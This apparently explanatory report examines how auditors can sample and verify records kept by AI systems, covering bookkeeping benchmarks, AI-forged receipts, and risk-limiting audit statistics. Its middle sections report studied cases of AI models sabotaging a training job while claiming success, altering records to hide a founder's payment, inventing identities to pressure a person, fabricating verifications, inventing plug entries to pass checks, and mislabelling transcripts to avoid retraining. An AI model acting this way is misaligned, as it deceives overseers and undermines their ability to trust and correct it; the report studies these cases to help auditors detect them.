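People wrote the false records at HealthSouth, Parmalat and Wirecard. When an AI system writes the records, it may make honest mistakes, a person may use it to forge documents, or it may misreport its own work. Ordinary random sampling works well for most honest mistakes but much less well for forgery and misreporting, where the auditor depends on evidence that the system and its user did not write.

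### Language models that keep the books

Penrose Labs tested models on month-by-month bookkeeping in AccountingBench (2025), using one year of data from a software firm with millions of dollars in revenue. It compared the models' balances with those of a certified accountant. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1 percent of the accountant. Later in the year, balances were off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars. According to Public Accountant, the models sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, and then struggled to correct the entries.

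Even so, the models kept passing the checks that the totals agreed. A reader in a discussion thread on frontpage quoted Penrose's explanation that a model could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", which Penrose had told the models not to do. Another reader pointed out that human bookkeepers do this too and call the result a plug entry.

A check is worthless as evidence if the model wrote a plug entry to satisfy it. Plug entries are also hard to find by sampling. If a model adds one a month to a year's ledger of 40,000 entries, a random sample of 299 has a 9 percent chance of including at least one of the twelve. A program that lists every entry without a supporting document would find the invented ones. It would miss a plug entry that uses a genuine but unrelated transaction, although a search for documents that support two entries might find it.

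Newer models have done better, at least on small jobs. In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a year of bank and card-payment data from a small business with 398 customer charges. The model asked a few questions, such as what a $300 payment was for, and produced the financial statements in about six minutes. Its closing cash of $2,728.70 matched the two balances that Moriarity looked up himself. This is good evidence that the cash figure was right, because the model didn't control those balances, but it doesn't show that the model put each expense in the right category.

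Companies that sell accounting software report mixed results. Digits once found that no general-purpose model classified more than 70 percent of 17,792 transactions correctly. It later claimed, in *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, that the newest models beat outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions. An engineer at DualEntry told Accounting Today that a model can score 92 percent at choosing a category but only 30 to 40 percent at writing a journal entry with several lines.

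*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks in ten invented companies. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made data, built the test with Ramp, which sells expense software. Experts wrote about 14 requirements for each task, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of them. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks entirely right on all eight tries.

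The designers selected companies whose tasks had proved hard for earlier models, so these error rates don't represent everyday bookkeeping. The test also covers only one month-end for each company, so it can't show whether errors build up over a year, as they did in Penrose's test.

Some of the errors would get past a routine inspection. Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An auditor who checked only that the entry had a supporting document would accept it. In another task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared a ledger balance of $0.00 with an account balance of $0.00 and reported that they reconciled. Both balances omitted $23,500 of lawyers' fees that the firm should have recorded as an asset.

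*FinBalance* (2026) tested how well AI models prepare balance sheets, and the best score for an exactly correct one was 46 percent. To test whether feedback helps, software in one version told each model where its balance sheet differed from its own entries and let it revise once. But 230 of the 710 cases contain a planted contradiction that the model should report. A model that missed the contradiction received a list of differences between totals, which could encourage it to make the totals match without reporting the contradiction.

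### Common mistakes and rare ones

A model that keeps books tends to treat similar records alike, so many of its mistakes come in groups. Suppose the wholesaler's model wrongly includes sales tax in the cost of every purchase from German suppliers, who send a tenth of the invoices. A random sample of 29 purchases has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these. Once the auditor sees the cause, they can list all the other German purchases with a query instead of estimating how many there are.

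Errors as large as those in Penrose's test are also easy to find. If 15 percent of the euros in an account were wholly false, an auditor who picked 19 euros at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. But the sample has to cover the whole year, because the strongest models' accounts for the first month were nearly right.

Mistakes with a rare trigger are much harder to find. Suppose the model books a sale twice whenever a customer changes an order on the day of delivery, and this happens 20 times among 40,000 sales entries. A random sample of 299 has a 14 percent chance of including one of the 20 false entries. The auditor would have to examine about 5,600 entries to raise the chance to 95 percent.

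Whether this matters depends on the amounts. Twenty entries of average size come to about €30,000, which is trivial in an account of €61 million. If each were for €100,000, a monetary-unit sample of 100 would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time. The auditor has a bigger problem if the rare trigger makes the model understate a sale or omit it, since monetary-unit sampling seldom finds understated sales and never finds omitted ones.

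Unlike conventional software, a language model may also handle the same task correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. In tests by Benchek and colleagues, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5 percent of the tasks at least once in eight tries, but no model came close to solving that share on all eight. If a conventional program applies a fixed tax rule, an auditor can learn a great deal from testing it on one invoice, but one correct invoice from a language model is weaker evidence about the next.

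### Receipts and invoices made with AI

Unlike an honest mistake, a forged document is designed to escape the auditor's notice. Free AI tools now let anyone make a convincing receipt in seconds, according to the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW, 2025).

The most widely quoted figures on AI-made receipts come from AppZen, which sells software that checks employees' expense claims. AI-made receipts accounted for none of the fake receipts AppZen detected in March 2025, about 14 percent that September and 70.8 percent by mid-May 2026. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that the last figure is based on 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. The receipts totalled $148,143, or about $100 each. Before AI tools took over, people generally made fake receipts with templates from specialised websites, according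 to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026).

A rising share of AI-made receipts among detected fakes doesn't prove that there are more fakes. Some forgers may have switched to AI tools, and AppZen's software may have become better at recognising AI-made images. AppZen's chief technology officer said that fake receipts were still "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*.

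Other figures are even less direct. Ramp's software flagged more than $1 million of fraudulent invoices in 90 days, but that total isn't limited to AI-made invoices. SAP Concur, another seller of expense software, found that Google searches for "AI receipts" rose by 340 percent between September and November 2025, but some of those searches may have come from people trying to detect such receipts. In a British and American survey by Atomik Research for Emburse, which also sells expense software, some employees had used AI only to recreate a lost receipt, while about three times as many had invented a purchase.

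None of these numbers gives the recognition probability *d* for AI-made documents. AppZen can count the fakes its software caught but not those it missed. To measure *d*, a researcher would have to mix a known number of AI-made invoices with genuine ones and count how many of the AI-made ones the checkers pick out, as Sauls did when he planted errors in confirmation letters. The result would go out of date whenever the image tools improved.

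When fake receipts are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine receipts than fake ones. If one receipt in a thousand is fake, a program that catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine receipts produces about eleven false alarms for each fake it catches. The auditor would have to tell them apart, probably by asking the restaurant or checking the card payment.

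A $100 dinner expense is very different from the invoices behind a published sales total. In City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*, Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the accounting firm MHA, said that his firm had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data. The firm may have missed some forgeries, since it can count only those it recognises. Shaunak did say that finance teams were increasingly using AI to draft explanations and technical papers.

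### When all the documents agree

Auditors get much of their assurance from agreement between documents. In a sale of twelve pumps, for example, the purchase order, delivery note, invoice and ledger entry all show the same quantity, price and customer. A forger has to make every document agree with every other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of documents. Five documents form 10 pairs, and 20 documents form 190.

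Suppose someone forging by hand has a 2 percent chance of creating a contradiction in each pair of documents, independently of the other pairs. Five forged documents would agree completely 82 percent of the time, but 20 would do so only 2 percent of the time. If genuine sets of 20 agree completely 95 percent of the time, complete agreement is about 44 times as likely from a genuine set as from a forged one, so it is strong evidence that the set is genuine.

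A forger can now write one table of invented facts and have a program produce a set of 20 documents from it. The documents agree because they have the same source. Complete agreement is then at least as likely from a forged set as from a genuine one, so it is not evidence that the set is genuine. Checking more documents produced from the same table doesn't help the auditor, because they will agree too.

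AI systems can also produce false documents much faster than people can. The firm with a million sales needed 30,000 of them before the draw. At ten minutes each, people would need 5,000 hours to make them. At ten seconds each, a program would need 83 hours, or 50 minutes if 100 programs ran at once. A firm with these tools can make the false documents before the auditor requests any, so copying every document before the draw won't stop it.

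The forger's table doesn't change records that other people keep, so a bank's list of payments, a customs declaration or a haulier's log can still contradict it. For evidence that comes only from inside the firm, Esther Mallowah of ICAEW told City AM that auditors "may need to be present when key pieces of evidence are generated". An auditor could attend a stock count, but not 40,000 sales spread over a year.

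Replies from outside parties may also become easier to fake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which AI agents had open internet access. In one case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a real person to approve its work. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The person it had pressed refused to approve the work.

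Agents took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 10 of the 122 test runs, for which AISI had switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent invented identities and used them without anyone telling it to deceive, which matters to auditors. A dishonest firm that wanted invented customers to answer confirmation requests by email would once have needed an accomplice to write as each of them. Auditors therefore have more reason to find the customer's address in an independent source and to check whether the customer ever paid.

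### Agents that change records or misreport their own work

An agent with access to a firm's files can also alter records for its user. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated a founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. He asked the agent to tidy the asset file and called the payment an outdated planning entry. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 removed the payment and added a general reserve, leaving a total of $180,000, the figure the founder had announced to investors. It later refused to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment.

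The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the model changed records in a way that could hide evidence against the founder. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, and the researchers had searched for situations that produce failures. OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask an agent to help with fraud.

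In these runs the deception began with a person, but Lynch and colleagues also found agents that concealed their own actions. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI laboratory's experiment, then ran the training job for it. The model secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so the job ran without applying the change the researchers wanted. It then reported that the job had "COMPLETED successfully". The job's logs and output files looked normal.

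Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did. In 12 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test, so its behaviour in real work could differ.

In the case the researchers describe in most detail, Gemini did not mention the replacement when asked for a general summary, and admitted it only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved file. An auditor could also have found the replacement without asking, by comparing the file the job loaded with the approved one. The log entry recording success would not have revealed it, because the job had finished.

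Developers report similar problems on a smaller scale. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a blog post by thezvi, summarizes Anthropic's system card for that model, which describes its tests before release. The post lists cases in which the model falsely claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes and fabricated a verification. dave-engineer (2025) describes a test in which evaluators gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results that the user could not see. In some instances the model misled the user by leaving out what it had found. An auditor can detect such an omission by comparing the answer with the search results.

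Newer AI models seem to misreport their own work less often. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures from one evaluation, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised its coding work dishonestly 65.2 percent of the time and the newer model did so 4.6 percent of the time. In September 2026, the company reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Anthropic's monitoring still caught rare cases in which the model worked around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

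These cases appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions that Anthropic monitored. They resemble the fault that the online shop fears most, an agent claiming an approval that nobody gave.

| Share of reports that are false | Reports to examine for a 95 percent chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 65.2% | 3 |
| 4.6% | 64 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

As AI systems make fewer false reports, the remaining ones become harder to find by sampling. This is acceptable if they are about trivial things, but a rare false report may concern a large payment. Measured rates of false reports also include only the cases that evaluators or monitoring recognised. OpenAI gives a similar caution about its own tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

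### Whether AI-kept records are easier to audit

Records made by AI systems may be easier to audit than records made by people. An AI system can link every entry to its source document and give a written reason for it, which few bookkeepers have time to do. Moriarity asked his model to note its decisions and the reasons for them, and it wrote 198 lines of notes for a business with less than $20,000 of sales. Because the records are machine-readable, the auditor can test all of them for missing documents, duplicates and broken rules, and use sampling only for checks that need a person.

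In a field study by Choi and Xie, accountants who used AI software kept ledgers that were 12 percent more detailed and closed the month 7.5 days sooner, according to MIT Sloan. Detail helps an auditor, since one entry per invoice is easier to trace than one entry for a week's purchases. But the study gives little evidence about books that an AI system keeps alone, because it covered accountants using software.

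Agents may also leave evidence of intent. When Gemini decided to replace the file, its written reasoning included a plan to "intervene subtly", something a dishonest bookkeeper rarely writes down. But Lynch and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so an auditor can't treat a transcript with no sign of deception as proof that the agent was honest.

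In a firm with human staff, one person usually enters an invoice, another approves it and a third makes the payment, so a false payment often requires two people to cooperate. If one AI system does all three jobs, no second person has to agree. Using three copies of the same model doesn't truly separate the duties, because an instruction or misreading that causes an error in one copy will probably affect the others.

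An explanation that a model drafts from a ledger can repeat the ledger's false entries. Suppose an auditor asks why a wholesaler's customers owe 20 percent more than last year, and the finance team has a model draft the answer from the ledger. If the ledger contains invented sales to slow-paying customers, the model may answer that slow-paying customers bought more. That explanation fits the ledger whether or not the sales took place, so the auditor should check it against something else, such as the customers' payments.

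Records kept by AI systems are easier to check against each other and against the firm's rules than records kept by people. But it is just as hard to establish whether a recorded event took place, and harder if the AI system replaces a clerk who would have noticed, for example, that pumps recorded as sold had never left the warehouse.

### When the auditor's tool resembles the record-keeper

Auditors also use AI tools, some of which may be built on the same models as the client's software or on similar ones. Such a tool can reperform the client's work on all 40,000 entries, but it can also repeat the client's mistakes.

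*MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests 20 agents on building financial spreadsheets. In one task, seven of them misread the question and gave the balance of the company's share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the cash movement, 26.4 million. If a client used one of those seven for this task and the auditor picked one of the other 19 at random to check it, there would be a 32 percent chance that both agents gave the same wrong figure, about 35 times the correct one.

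Better models don't necessarily remove this problem. Misreadings and poor judgement caused 85 percent of the wrong attempts by the 12 strongest agents in the benchmark, compared with 52 percent for the other eight. The stronger agents made far fewer errors in building the spreadsheet, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgement.

AI systems from different developers can make the same errors, so choosing a tool from another developer isn't a complete safeguard. Benchek and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the company's total. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 posted the same kind of incorrect cost difference, taken from the same source.

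A shared mistake lowers *d* for the very errors that the record-keeper makes. Suppose the client's model gets 800 of the 40,000 entries wrong, or 2 percent. A tool that misses 5 percent of errors at random would leave 40 of them. If the tool shares the misreading behind half of the errors, it misses all 400 of those and 20 of the rest, so 420 remain. The auditor couldn't detect the shared misreading from the tool's accuracy on ordinary test cases. A person who doesn't share the misreading would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the 420 in a random sample of 299 entries.

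A tool may also detect a fault but deliberately not report it. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether an AI agent had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had refused on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges that transcripts with this label would be used to train such behaviour out of future models.

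Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 percent of their calls, compared with 1 to 14 percent for four models from other developers. The Claude models' written reasoning often acknowledged that the agent had refused and then explained why the true label would have bad effects. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74 to 3 percent, so the threatened training had affected its labels.

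The comparison between developers is less secure, because the researchers chose refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to care about and didn't look equally hard for subjects that would sway the other developers' models. Still, an auditor who used the worst of these judges would have a *d* of at most 0.14 on such cases. Finding a 1 percent rate of disobedience would then take about 2,100 transcripts instead of 299, even if each judgement were independent of the others.

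A stricter definition of compliance in the instructions reduced wrong labels from the Claude judges to between 7 and 23 percent. Several judges then often gave no valid label, mostly because they refused the task. A refusal is much better for an auditor than a false label, because it shows which transcripts a person still needs to read. But even with an explicit option to decline, some Claude judges gave the wrong label in up to 27 percent of calls.

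AI tools can also choose badly before they examine any record. In 2025 ICAEW gave several AI assistants the same audit case. Claude rated the risk as low and proposed a tolerable misstatement of 75 percent of the overall limit, partly because the client was a long-standing one. It missed that a new finance director and high staff turnover might point to weak controls. If the overall limit is €2 million on a €50 million account, a tolerable misstatement of 75 percent means that a monetary-unit sample of 100 is enough if it contains no errors. At 60 percent, which another assistant's more cautious view of the risk would support, the sample must be 125.

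AI checkers do well when someone else supplies the right answer. Benchek and colleagues had a language model grade other models' work against requirements that experts had written in advance, such as a total of $23,500. The grader agreed with the majority view of three experts on 97.1 percent of 1,687 requirements. Of the 867 requirements that a model had failed to meet, the grader wrongly passed 28, so its *d* was about 0.97. An auditor's tool can work in nearly the same way if it compares the ledger with the bank's own list of payments. If it has only the client's ledger and documents, it has to work out the right answer from the same material that the client's system read.

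## Designing a sample of AI-kept records

Suppose a retail chain has an AI system read, approve and pay its suppliers' invoices. In one year the system pays 2 million invoices worth €400 million and keeps the list of payments. The chain's auditor can tolerate a misstatement of up to €4 million, where a misstatement is money the chain paid but did not owe.

### Two million payments

The tolerable misstatement is €4 million, 1 percent of the total, so the auditor needs 300 selections (400 × 3.00 / 4), one in every €1.33 million. The auditor copies the complete list, checks that it adds up to €400 million, and only then picks the random starting point. The average payment, €200, has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of selection. Any payment of €1.33 million or more is certain to be selected.

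For each selected payment, the auditor needs evidence that neither the AI system nor the chain's staff could have altered. The bank can confirm how much money left the chain's account, when, and which account received it. The supplier can confirm what it billed and what it received. The auditor gets the bank's data directly from the bank and contacts suppliers at the addresses listed in a company register, because the AI system may have copied an address in its own supplier file from a forged invoice.

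If the auditor asks a supplier whether invoice 4471 was for €900, an honest supplier will say yes even if the AI system paid the invoice twice. The auditor would do better to ask what the supplier billed, which payments it received for that invoice, and which account they went into.

| What went wrong | Bank's data | Supplier's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The list shows €900 but the bank sent €9,000 | Exposes it | Exposes it |
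| A fraudster changed the account number on a genuine invoice | Agrees with the list | Exposes it |
| Someone invented an invoice in a real supplier's name | Agrees with the list | Exposes it |
| The system paid an invoice twice | Agrees with the list | Exposes it if the auditor asks about payments received |
| The supplier billed for goods it never delivered | Agrees with the list | Confirms the false invoice |

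If all 300 payments agree with both sources, the upper limit on the misstatement is €4 million at 95 percent confidence. That amount could still include almost 20,000 false payments of average size.

If the bank supplies a machine-readable file of every payment, a program can compare all 2 million with the AI system's list. The auditor then needs a sample only for the letters to suppliers. The 300 letters are the expensive part, and the result depends on how many suppliers answer. If one payment remains unresolved and the auditor counts it as wholly false, the limit rises from €4 million to €6.3 million. With 30 unresolved payments, it would be about €54 million, which is too high to be useful.

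An auditor who expects a few cases that can't be resolved should therefore draw more than 300 payments from the start. With a sample of 475, the auditor can count one payment as wholly false and still accept the account. A second source that the AI system doesn't write also helps. In Italy, for instance, companies send most of their invoices through a platform run by the tax authority, so a copy exists outside the records of both buyer and seller.

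### What a clean result leaves out

The design samples from the AI system's own list, so it can't detect payments that the system made but didn't list. To find these, the auditor also samples from the bank's list and looks for each payment in the AI system's records. Suppose the bank's list of supplier payments totals €406 million, and the extra €6 million went to accounts that don't appear in the AI system's list. A sample of 300 euros from the bank's list would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of these payments. Comparing the two totals would reveal the gap without any sampling. Neither check covers an account at a bank the auditor doesn't know about. Invoices that the system should have paid but didn't are missing from both lists, so the auditor has to look for them in the suppliers' statements.

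The design cannot detect fraud in which the suppliers take part. If €10 million of the payments went to such suppliers, the sample would contain seven or eight of those payments on average, and the suppliers would confirm every one. The auditor needs confirmation from a party with no share in the money, such as the shop that should have received the goods. For consultancy or advertising, there may be no such party. A program can at least compare every supplier's bank account with those of the chain's employees.

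A single false payment of €40,000 has a 3 percent chance of selection, and raising that to 95 percent would take 9,500 picks. The 3 percent chance is acceptable if the auditor only wants to know whether the total is roughly right, since €40,000 is a hundredth of the tolerable misstatement, but not if the payment was a bribe.

### Ten million actions

Amount is an even poorer guide to harm when the records describe what an agent did. Suppose an AI agent running a company's computer systems takes 10 million actions in a year, such as reading files, changing settings and sending messages, and one of them deletes the only backup of the customer database. A random sample of 300 actions has a 0.003 percent chance of including the deletion. If all 300 turn out to be harmless, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the actions were harmful, but that could still mean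 almost 100,000 harmful actions. To have a 95 percent chance of including the deletion, the auditor would have to examine 9.5 million actions.

Monetary-unit sampling works for large items because the recorded amount shows which items could do the most damage. An action has no recorded amount, so the auditor must rank actions another way. Perhaps only 4,000 of the 10 million could delete data, move money or send files out of the company, and the auditor can examine all 4,000. The ranking should be based on data from the systems that carried out the actions, not on the agent's descriptions of them. Otherwise a harmful action with a harmless-sounding description will be left out of the group, as HealthSouth's false assets were because they stayed below a dollar amount.

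Some harm also builds up over many steps that each look harmless. An agent could copy a customer database in 5,000 small queries, each similar to those it makes for ordinary work. Auditors are more likely to detect this if they sample whole tasks instead of single actions and add up what the agent read, changed and sent in each task.

The company could also have a second AI system read the entire log. If that system flagged a harmful action 90 percent of the time and wrongly flagged one harmless action in a thousand, it would flag about 10,000 actions. A person could read those in 333 hours at two minutes each, and the chance of finding the deletion would be 90 percent instead of 0.003 percent. The flagging rates are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure for a kind of harm that has never occurred.

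Sampling works well for checking claims about how often an agent does something. If the company claims that the agent reports its routine work correctly at least 99 percent of the time, the auditor can draw 299 reports and compare each with the system where the agent did the work. Because the auditor draws the sample after the reports are written, an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test can't tell which ones will be checked. Sampling doesn't suit a claim that the agent never did something, because a single record outside the sample can make the claim false.

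| Claim about the agent | Outside record | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| It misreports less than 1 percent of its routine tasks | The systems where it did the work | Sample 299 reports |
| It never sent customer data out of the company | The log of the company's network gateway | Search every entry |
| It never opened the salary files | The file server, if it logs reading | Search every entry, if the log exists |
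| It reported every fault it noticed | None | Plant faults and count the reports |

The last two rows point to actions that leave no outside trace. A payment appears at the bank and an email appears on the recipient's server, but many file systems keep no lasting record of who read a file. Notes that an agent writes to itself and deletes may also leave no trace, as may messages that two agents exchange through an unlogged shared memory. Omissions are the hardest case. If an agent notices a security hole and doesn't mention it, or does a task less well than it could, no log contains an entry for what it held back.

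A company can create some of these traces in advance by having the file server log every read and keeping that log where the agent can't write to it. To test for omissions, the auditor can plant faults. If an agent reports all of 59 planted faults, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the agent would miss or conceal fewer than 5 percent of faults of that kind. This assumes the agent can't tell planted faults from real ones, which auditors of human bookkeepers also have to assume.

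### Predictions that steer the sample

The retail chain's auditor may also have an AI system, one that reads all 2 million invoices and scores how likely each payment is to be wrong. Ignoring the scores would waste information, but nobody knows how accurate they are for this chain's invoices this year. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, by Shubhanshu Shekhar and four colleagues, gives a way to use them. The auditor's confidence comes from drawing records at random and having a person check them, so it holds even if the scores are worthless.

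Let π<sub>*i*</sub> be a payment's share of the total recorded amount and *f<sub>i</sub>* its taint, here without regard to the direction of the error. The auditor wants to know *m*, the misstated share of all the money, which is the sum of π<sub>*i*</sub>*f<sub>i</sub>*. On each draw the auditor picks a payment that nobody has examined yet, with a probability *q<sub>i</sub>* of the auditor's choosing, finds its taint and computes

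*Z* = *f<sub>i</sub>* π<sub>*i*</sub> / *q<sub>i</sub>*.

On average, *Z* equals the misstated share that remains in the unexamined payments. Adding the misstated share already found to *Z* gives an estimate of *m*, and the auditor can average these estimates over all the draws.

Dividing by *q<sub>i</sub>* cancels the effect of steering, because suspicious payments are selected more often but each counts for less. For example, a payment might make up 0.1 percent of the money, with half of its amount false. If the auditor draws in proportion to amount, the payment has a 0.1 percent chance of selection and *Z* is 0.5. If a high score makes selection four times as likely, *Z* is only 0.125.

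The interval around the estimate comes from imaginary bets. For every possible value of *m*, the auditor starts with €1 and bets against that value. After each draw the auditor multiplies the stake money by

1 + λ(*Z* − μ),

where μ is the share that would still be misstated among the unexamined payments if that value of *m* were right, and λ is the size of the bet, which the auditor fixes before the draw. The stake money behaves like the running score in monetary-unit sampling. If the value is right, it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching €20, so the auditor strikes out every value whose bet gets there. At 95 percent confidence, the true *m* is among the values that remain.

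The auditor stops when the remaining values span less than a width set in advance, such as 5 percent of the money. The auditor can look at the result after each payment and stop at any point, as with the running score. An auditor who only wants to accept the account could stop as soon as the largest remaining value falls below the tolerable share. The method also works in batches, which is more practical than sending one letter at a time.

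Shekhar and colleagues offer two ways to use the scores. One is to draw payments in proportion to amount times score. If the scores were exactly right, every draw would give the same *Z* and the uncertainty would shrink as fast as possible. But the auditor must know in advance how far a score can be from the true taint, because a false payment with a very low score would produce a very large *Z*, and the bets must be small enough to allow for it. The paper's guarantee covers scores within a known percentage of the true taint. Most payments are correct, so their taint is zero, and only a score of zero is within any percentage of zero. Read literally, the condition requires an AI system that already identifies exactly which payments are correct.

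The other method does not require this knowledge. The auditor draws payments in proportion to their amounts and then uses the scores to correct for chance in which payments were drawn, which statisticians call a control variate. Suppose the average score per unexamined euro is 0.02, and the auditor draws a payment with a score of 0.9 that turns out to be wholly false. Its score is 0.88 above average, so with a full correction it counts as 0.12 instead of 1. A wholly false payment with a score of 0.01 counts as 1.01, so a false payment that the AI system missed keeps its full weight. The corrections average out to zero whatever the scores are. The auditor sets the strength of the correction from the earlier draws, and it shrinks towards zero if the scores prove unrelated to the errors.

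The evidence for the method comes from simulations and one set of housing sales. In all four simulated settings, sampling by amount gave narrower intervals than sampling every record with equal chance, especially where a few transactions held most of the money. The main comparison set a target width of 5 percent. Equal-chance sampling never reached it before the last record when it did not use the limit that comes from adding up what the auditor has examined. Scores within 10 percent of the truth further reduced the number of records needed. The control variate saved many records when the scores followed the true taints closely, and fewer as the scores became noisier.

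Those simulations make the method look better in one respect than it would on ordinary books. Every simulated transaction was misstated, either by 0.1 to 1 percent or by 40 to 50 percent, whereas most ordinary records are exactly right. The control variate test used a population of only 200 transactions. PricewaterhouseCoopers paid for the research and its staff discussed it with the researchers, but the paper reports no trial on a client's accounts.

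The method also assumes that the auditor's finding for each record is correct. If a person checks a forged invoice and accepts it, its taint enters the calculation as zero. The AI system that produced the scores may have read the same invoice and given it a low score, which would agree with the auditor's finding. A larger sample then narrows the interval around the misstatement visible in the documents, but the interval still leaves out the forged part. The guarantee holds even if the scores come from a tool that misses the same errors as the record-keeper, as long as the person checking the sampled payments asks the bank and the supplier about them.

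### When predictions save work

Predictions reduce the sample size most when errors are common and partial. A control variate narrows the spread of the estimates by a factor that depends on the correlation between scores and taints. For the same precision, the auditor needs about a fifth as many records at a correlation of 0.9, about three quarters as many at 0.5, and practically the same number at 0.1. Stock records are a promising case, since auditors have found errors in a sixth or more of the items.

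When accounts are nearly clean, the AI system's scores no longer reduce the sample an auditor needs. If the guarantee must hold even when the scores are wrong, the auditor has to allow for every false payment being among those the system scored as safe. Ruling out a misstated share of 1 percent then takes about 299 clean picks, however good the scores are.

Steering can make a clean result weaker. Suppose the chain's payments include €4 million that is false, and the AI system marks €8 million as suspicious, including €3.6 million of the false payments. If the auditor takes half the picks from the suspicious payments and half from the whole list, 12 picks give a 95 percent chance of finding a false payment, against 299 without steering. But if the picks come back clean, the auditor can rely only on the half from the whole list, and so needs about 598 picks in total to rule out a 1 percent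 misstatement. Steering is therefore useful when the auditor suspects fraud, but not when the auditor expects to sign a clean report.

Statisticians have since extended the idea beyond auditing. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) have a person check the items about which the model is least certain and use the model's predictions for the rest. They prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid for any model, and report that the method reaches the same accuracy with far fewer checked items on data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research. An auditor using this method would focus more on invoices the model is unsure about than on those it confidently labels false.

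The weak point of this approach is its reliance on the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), poor estimates can make the results noisy and the intervals wide. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call the approach brittle when the estimates are noisy, and propose learning from the data how strongly to follow them. In these methods, misleading estimates make more work for the auditor, but the confidence level is meant to stay the same.

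*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, 2026) presents a method that chooses each item from all those that remain and updates its predictions as results arrive. On eight datasets, its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. In the vast majority of settings, it beat an earlier method that goes through the items in a fixed order. However, choosing items this way sometimes gave worse results than simpler methods, including picking items with equal chance.

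*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines steering with a control variate. Its intervals reached their stated confidence with substantially fewer checked items than existing methods, but that confidence holds only in the limit of large samples. Auditors have reason to be wary of such limits, since the textbook methods that Stringer rejected also relied on them. The betting method of Shekhar and colleagues works for any number of draws.

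An auditor may also want to check a ratio, such as the share of fraudulent refund requests that an agent caught. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on biodiversity data, estimates such ratios by placing two bets against each possible value, one that the true ratio is higher and one that it is lower. At 95 percent confidence, it keeps the values for which neither bet has reached €40. The paper treats the number of species in a dataset separately, because one record can add a species to the count. One record can also disprove a claim that an agent never did a certain thing.

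### Audit duties on AI developers

Companies that develop the most capable AI models will soon have to hire auditors to examine their models as well as their accounts. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper to the act, also known as SB 315. Federal legislators have circulated a draft bill under which the government would license the auditors.

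The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. From January 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The auditor follows "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices, and reports any material deviations. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a body of rules that covers sampling, but the act doesn't specify whether it means those rules, and its audit section doesn't mention sampling.

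Much of what the framework has to cover produces records, and only some of them call for a sample.

| Subject of the framework | Records | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reviews before a model's release | Perhaps a dozen a year | Examine every one |
| Safeguards against dangerous requests | Users' requests, possibly billions | Random sample from the server logs |
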